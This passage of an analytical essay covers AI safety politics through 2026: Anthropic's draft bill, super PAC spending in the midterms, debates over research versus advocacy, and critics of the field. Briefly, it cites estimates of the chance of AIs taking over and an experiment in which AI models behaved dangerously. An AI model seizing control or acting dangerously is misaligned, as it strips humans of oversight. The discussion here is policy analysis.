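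Supporters of cooperation had long argued that a well-intentioned leading AI company would have influence in Washington and use it to get strong laws. The draft is evidence against this, because Anthropic used its influence to offer lawmakers a weaker bill than the one they already had. But about six weeks later, Dario Amodei called for evaluators inside the companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself, both of which are in the SAFE AI Act. His allies' criticism may have changed his mind, or he may have already held these views but thought Congress would not accept them. In either case, the groups that criticised the draft were right not to leave the details to Anthropic.

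### The 2026 elections

Groups that wanted stricter AI laws also began to spend heavily on elections, which hardly anyone in the community had done before. They mostly used super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, used federal spending records to describe the main networks:

| Network | Main donors | Results in November |
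|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, which opposes strict rules | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), and Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million together) | Lost three competitive races and won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First, which supports binding rules | Anthropic ($40 million to its nonprofit arm), Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
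| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which attack candidates friendly to the AI industry | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | All their targets lost |

Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president, so the leaders of two companies with roots in the AI safety community were paying for opposite sides. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic barred Public First's nonprofit arm from spending the company's gift on elections. That restriction may matter less than it seems, because the group can use the gift for its other work and ask other donors to pay for campaigns.

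By 6 November, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million, including $44.4 million from groups that wanted stricter rules or attacked the industry's allies. That $44.4 million is more than twice the $20 million a year that a former employee of the Center for AI Policy had guessed went to all direct advocacy. But the guess excluded much election spending, and some of the groups that spent the $44.4 million care more about jobs and corporate power than about extinction.

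Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a much larger figure, over $180 million, because it counts donations to political groups rather than super PAC spending on races. It also counts Anthropic as part of the industry. Members of the AI safety community might object, since Anthropic supported tighter rules than OpenAI's president did. But both were trying to influence who would regulate them, and the leaked bill suggests that an outsider has reason to be suspicious of both.

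The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on all the year's primaries, and Sledge found that 42% of that, $21.3 million, was spent supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. The industry became more cautious after the primaries. By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Public anger about data centres and jobs had grown, and candidates might not have wanted the industry's help.

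Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". This exaggerates what its money achieved. Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives, and party explains the results much better than AI spending does. All four Democrats whom Gage lists as Public First's candidates won, but only one of its five Republicans did. In Florida's 25th district, Public First's Republican lost to a Democrat supported by Leading the Future.

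The two groups that attacked the industry's allies have a similar problem. They claimed eleven wins in eleven attempts, but both had opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they defeated ten people. Nearly all of them were Republicans, in a terrible year for Republicans. The industry's record is also slightly unclear. On the morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Leading the Future had entered only one competitive race, in South Carolina. A few days later, Gage counted three.

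Voters cared about AI, but few considered it their top issue. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that less than 0.5% named AI or data centres as their most important issue in a national poll in October. In an NBC exit poll, however, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The two results are compatible, because someone who votes mainly on the economy can also worry that AI will take jobs and raise electricity bills. One campaign advertisement in Montana also raised extinction, featuring Paul Christiano warning that AI might kill everyone. He had been among the more hopeful people when Muehlhauser asked about elites and AI in 2013.

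The elections may still have made strong laws more likely. The day after the vote, Hashim expected Congress to pass a tougher bill than the original FRONTIER Act within a few months, because the industry's defeats would make politicians less afraid of its money. Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, also won a seat in the House. But any bill would need Trump's signature and probably some Republican votes in the Senate.

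Public First supported candidates of both parties, so its strategy still reflects the early policy researchers' fear of making AI safety partisan. Losses among the Republicans it supported make this strategy harder, but they don't show that it was wrong. A party that has just lost badly will probably win again, and laws that only Democrats support could then be repealed, just as Biden's order was revoked.

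### Research or advocacy?

Election spending has grown much faster than the community's ordinary policy advocacy, and members still disagree about whether to do more ordinary advocacy. The Center for AI Policy's director made a detailed case for doing more in a series of posts in 2025. He argued that the main problem is AI companies' incentives, and that people already understand them well enough to act. An executive who releases a model early gets much of the profit and glory if it succeeds, while other people suffer most of the harm if it fails. He compared this to car makers, who could have fitted seat belts much earlier but had little reason to do so.

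The director's basic demand was that nobody should be able to release a billion-dollar model unless someone else checked the decision, such as an auditor, an insurer, a government regulator, or a safety researcher with legal protection against dismissal. He thought the "sign uncertainty" that had worried Muehlhauser was out of date. By 2023 Muehlhauser had listed some policies that he tentatively expected to help, and the director thought advocates should drop the word "tentatively".

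The director had argued that AI companies were unlikely to move abroad to escape regulation, since they already paid enormous rents to stay near San Francisco. One reader objected that strict American laws would still gradually shift investment to other countries. Another pointed out that a company would have to stop selling to Americans to escape American law. The director replied that losing a little American influence was worth it to avoid a large risk of catastrophe. A third reader suspected that technical research was more promising, since companies would readily adopt a cheap method of making AI safe, whereas advocates would have to defeat an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars. This reader agreed with the director after learning that he wanted to take people from policy research, not from technical work.

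The director had the stronger argument about simple checks such as audits, since a useless audit wastes only some money. His argument is less convincing for measures such as licensing, where a bad rule might stop safety research or protect the largest companies from competition. More research could still change what advocates should ask for on those measures.

He also estimated how many people do each kind of work on American AI governance. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The estimate depends on how he classified people, since someone at a think tank may both write papers and brief congressional staff. If a quarter of the researchers' time went to such briefings, there would be about 152 researchers and 106 advocates, and the ratio would fall to 1.4.

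The head of a French AI safety think tank used this ratio in a 2026 essay arguing that political will had become the main bottleneck. He wanted at least one advocate for every researcher, and perhaps three. About 73 of the 202.5 researchers in the director's figures would have to become advocates to make the two groups equal. He admitted that his own organisation does the work he wanted more people to fund.

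Much of his evidence came from meetings. He estimated that at least a third of the policymakers he had met in international forums had never seriously discussed the danger of losing control of AI. He had also seen advocates hide their real concerns. About ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for "red lines" that AI must not cross, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation without naming any specific risk, because they were afraid that officials would stop reading. His think tank hesitated for two weeks before refusing to sign. His own organisation had also removed the page about risks from its website to look more respectable, and he later regretted it.

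These stories are probably the best evidence that the old preference for expert influence has survived. The organisations advocated the way a cautious academic might, trying above all to seem reasonable to officials. This is sensible, since a group that frightens officials may not get a second meeting. But if every group makes the same choice, officials will hear many calls for regulation and never learn what the regulation is supposed to prevent.

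His estimate of what political will could achieve is shakier. Ryan Greenblatt, of the technical lab Redwood Research, had guessed that the chance of AIs taking over was about 45% if the world carried on much as before, and 7% under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt later raised the second figure to about 19%, which means an agreement would remove about 58% of the risk rather than 84%. Even the smaller benefit would be enormous. But these are one person's judgements about what an agreement would achieve, and they don't cover how much another hundred advocates would improve the chance of getting one.

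Some of the essay's other evidence can support the opposite conclusion. It cites research on political canvassing in which ten-minute conversations changed people's attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, a very small effect. The essay concludes that advocates must repeat the message many times, through different people, but a sceptic could equally conclude that persuasion is a poor use of talented people. The essay also reports that 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed superhuman AI or loss of control, and that the number was doubling about every five and a half months. If that continued, more than half of Congress would have done so within about 15 months. Advocates may have contributed to the increase, but frightening AI models surely did too.

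Research and advocacy also depend on each other. The French advocate showed every policymaker he met the same experiment, in which AI models had behaved dangerously. Much of what he had to show came from researchers, and most of the policymakers would never have heard of the experiment without advocates. A donor therefore can't use the ratio of 3.6 to decide which kind of work to fund next. The Center for AI Policy's trouble raising money is more informative, because it suggests that funders were passing over advocates who were ready to work.

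### The case against a movement

The writer Anton Leicht, who also opposed most proposals for a pause, accepts that the community should influence politicians but does not want it to build a mass movement. He made his case in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. His first objection is that AI changes too quickly for a movement, which needs a simple demand that its members can support for years. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would soon have been asking for something unworkable, and members may see a change of demand as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners can use death counts to decide what to ask for next, but an AI safety movement would have no similar way to count the extinctions it had prevented.

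He also predicted that other causes would take over the movement. Most people who dislike AI worry about jobs, the environment or powerful companies, and campaigners would need these people to draw a large crowd to a march. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with laws that did little about the worst risks.

Leicht's remaining objections concern reputation. In the summer of 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. He thinks it did so partly because senators believed the public opposition to the ban was genuine. If donors had visibly organised that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as fake. He also fears that a movement's wildest protesters would embarrass the experts, particularly if the same donors paid for both. He prefers small groups with a narrow purpose, such as Encode, a youth organisation that had campaigned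 against sexual images of children.

The 2026 elections support part of this. Voters decided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and the groups with the best record in the elections were more interested in who controls AI than in whether it might kill everyone. A local ban may slow AI slightly, or just move the data centre elsewhere. These results are worrying for anyone who hoped public anger about AI would automatically produce good safety laws.

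His fears about reputation look weaker so far. Donors and AI companies openly spent tens of millions of dollars on elections, and within a month members of Congress had proposed the strongest AI bills yet, so they evidently didn't dismiss public concern as something donors had invented. His point about changing demands also has a good answer. People marched for clean air without agreeing on an acceptable level of soot. An AI movement can similarly ask the government to set and update binding standards, as the groups did in September, and leave thresholds for computing power to a regulator.

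Leicht's advice resembles what the community's policy researchers believed in 2017. He wants experts to keep control of the message because they can change their minds quickly. Expert control does have that advantage, but it also has a drawback. In California and New York, experts and small groups got bills through the legislature, but governors then removed or vetoed the strongest parts. The governors might have decided differently if they had expected to lose votes over it.

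### Criticism from outside

Outsiders have complained that the community already had too much influence. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy fellows in Congress and federal departments through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. That December it reported that the RAND Corporation, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft the reporting rules in Biden's order. Critics said that a billionaire's money was turning officials' attention from present harms, such as biased algorithms, to speculative ones. Some also suspected that licences would protect the leading AI companies, several of which had ties to the same donor.

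The people involved had a fairly good defence. Congress has few technical experts and has used fellows paid by outside organisations for decades. The offices chose their own fellows, and Horizon said it did not tell fellows what to think. Advising the government is RAND's normal business. Industry also has far more access than the AI safety community. A campaign group counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior European Commission officials in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society.

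Nobody has shown that the fellows or RAND did anything improper, but the complaint had some merit. A donor can influence policy without giving orders by supporting people who already share its concerns, and voters would have had trouble finding out who was paying a particular adviser. Working quietly also hurt the field politically. Republicans came to associate AI safety with Biden and his advisers, and Leicht reported in 2025 that senior Trump administration officials readily dismissed advice they could trace to the field's main funders. An open campaign would also have had opponents, but they would have found it harder to portray the work as secret.

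Ben Landau-Taylor made a different criticism in a 2025 essay for the magazine *Palladium* about the "failed strategy" of people who fear AI. He argued that by spreading the belief that superintelligence was possible and would be immensely powerful, they had inspired people to found OpenAI and other AI companies. He said they were now telling governments the same thing, and that if governments responded as those founders had, the warnings would speed up the development of the technology they were meant to stop.

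Landau-Taylor's account of the companies is largely right, since OpenAI and Anthropic might not exist without people who feared AI. He is less convincing about governments. China and the United States had strong military and commercial reasons to develop AI whatever the AI safety community told them, and if it had stayed silent, officials would have heard only those reasons. By December 2026 American officials were trying to stay ahead of China while also restricting the release of dangerous models. But his warning still applies to the most ambitious proposals. A regulator with the power to set the pace of AI research could use that power to slow every American company, or to ensure that a project it favoured succeeded first.
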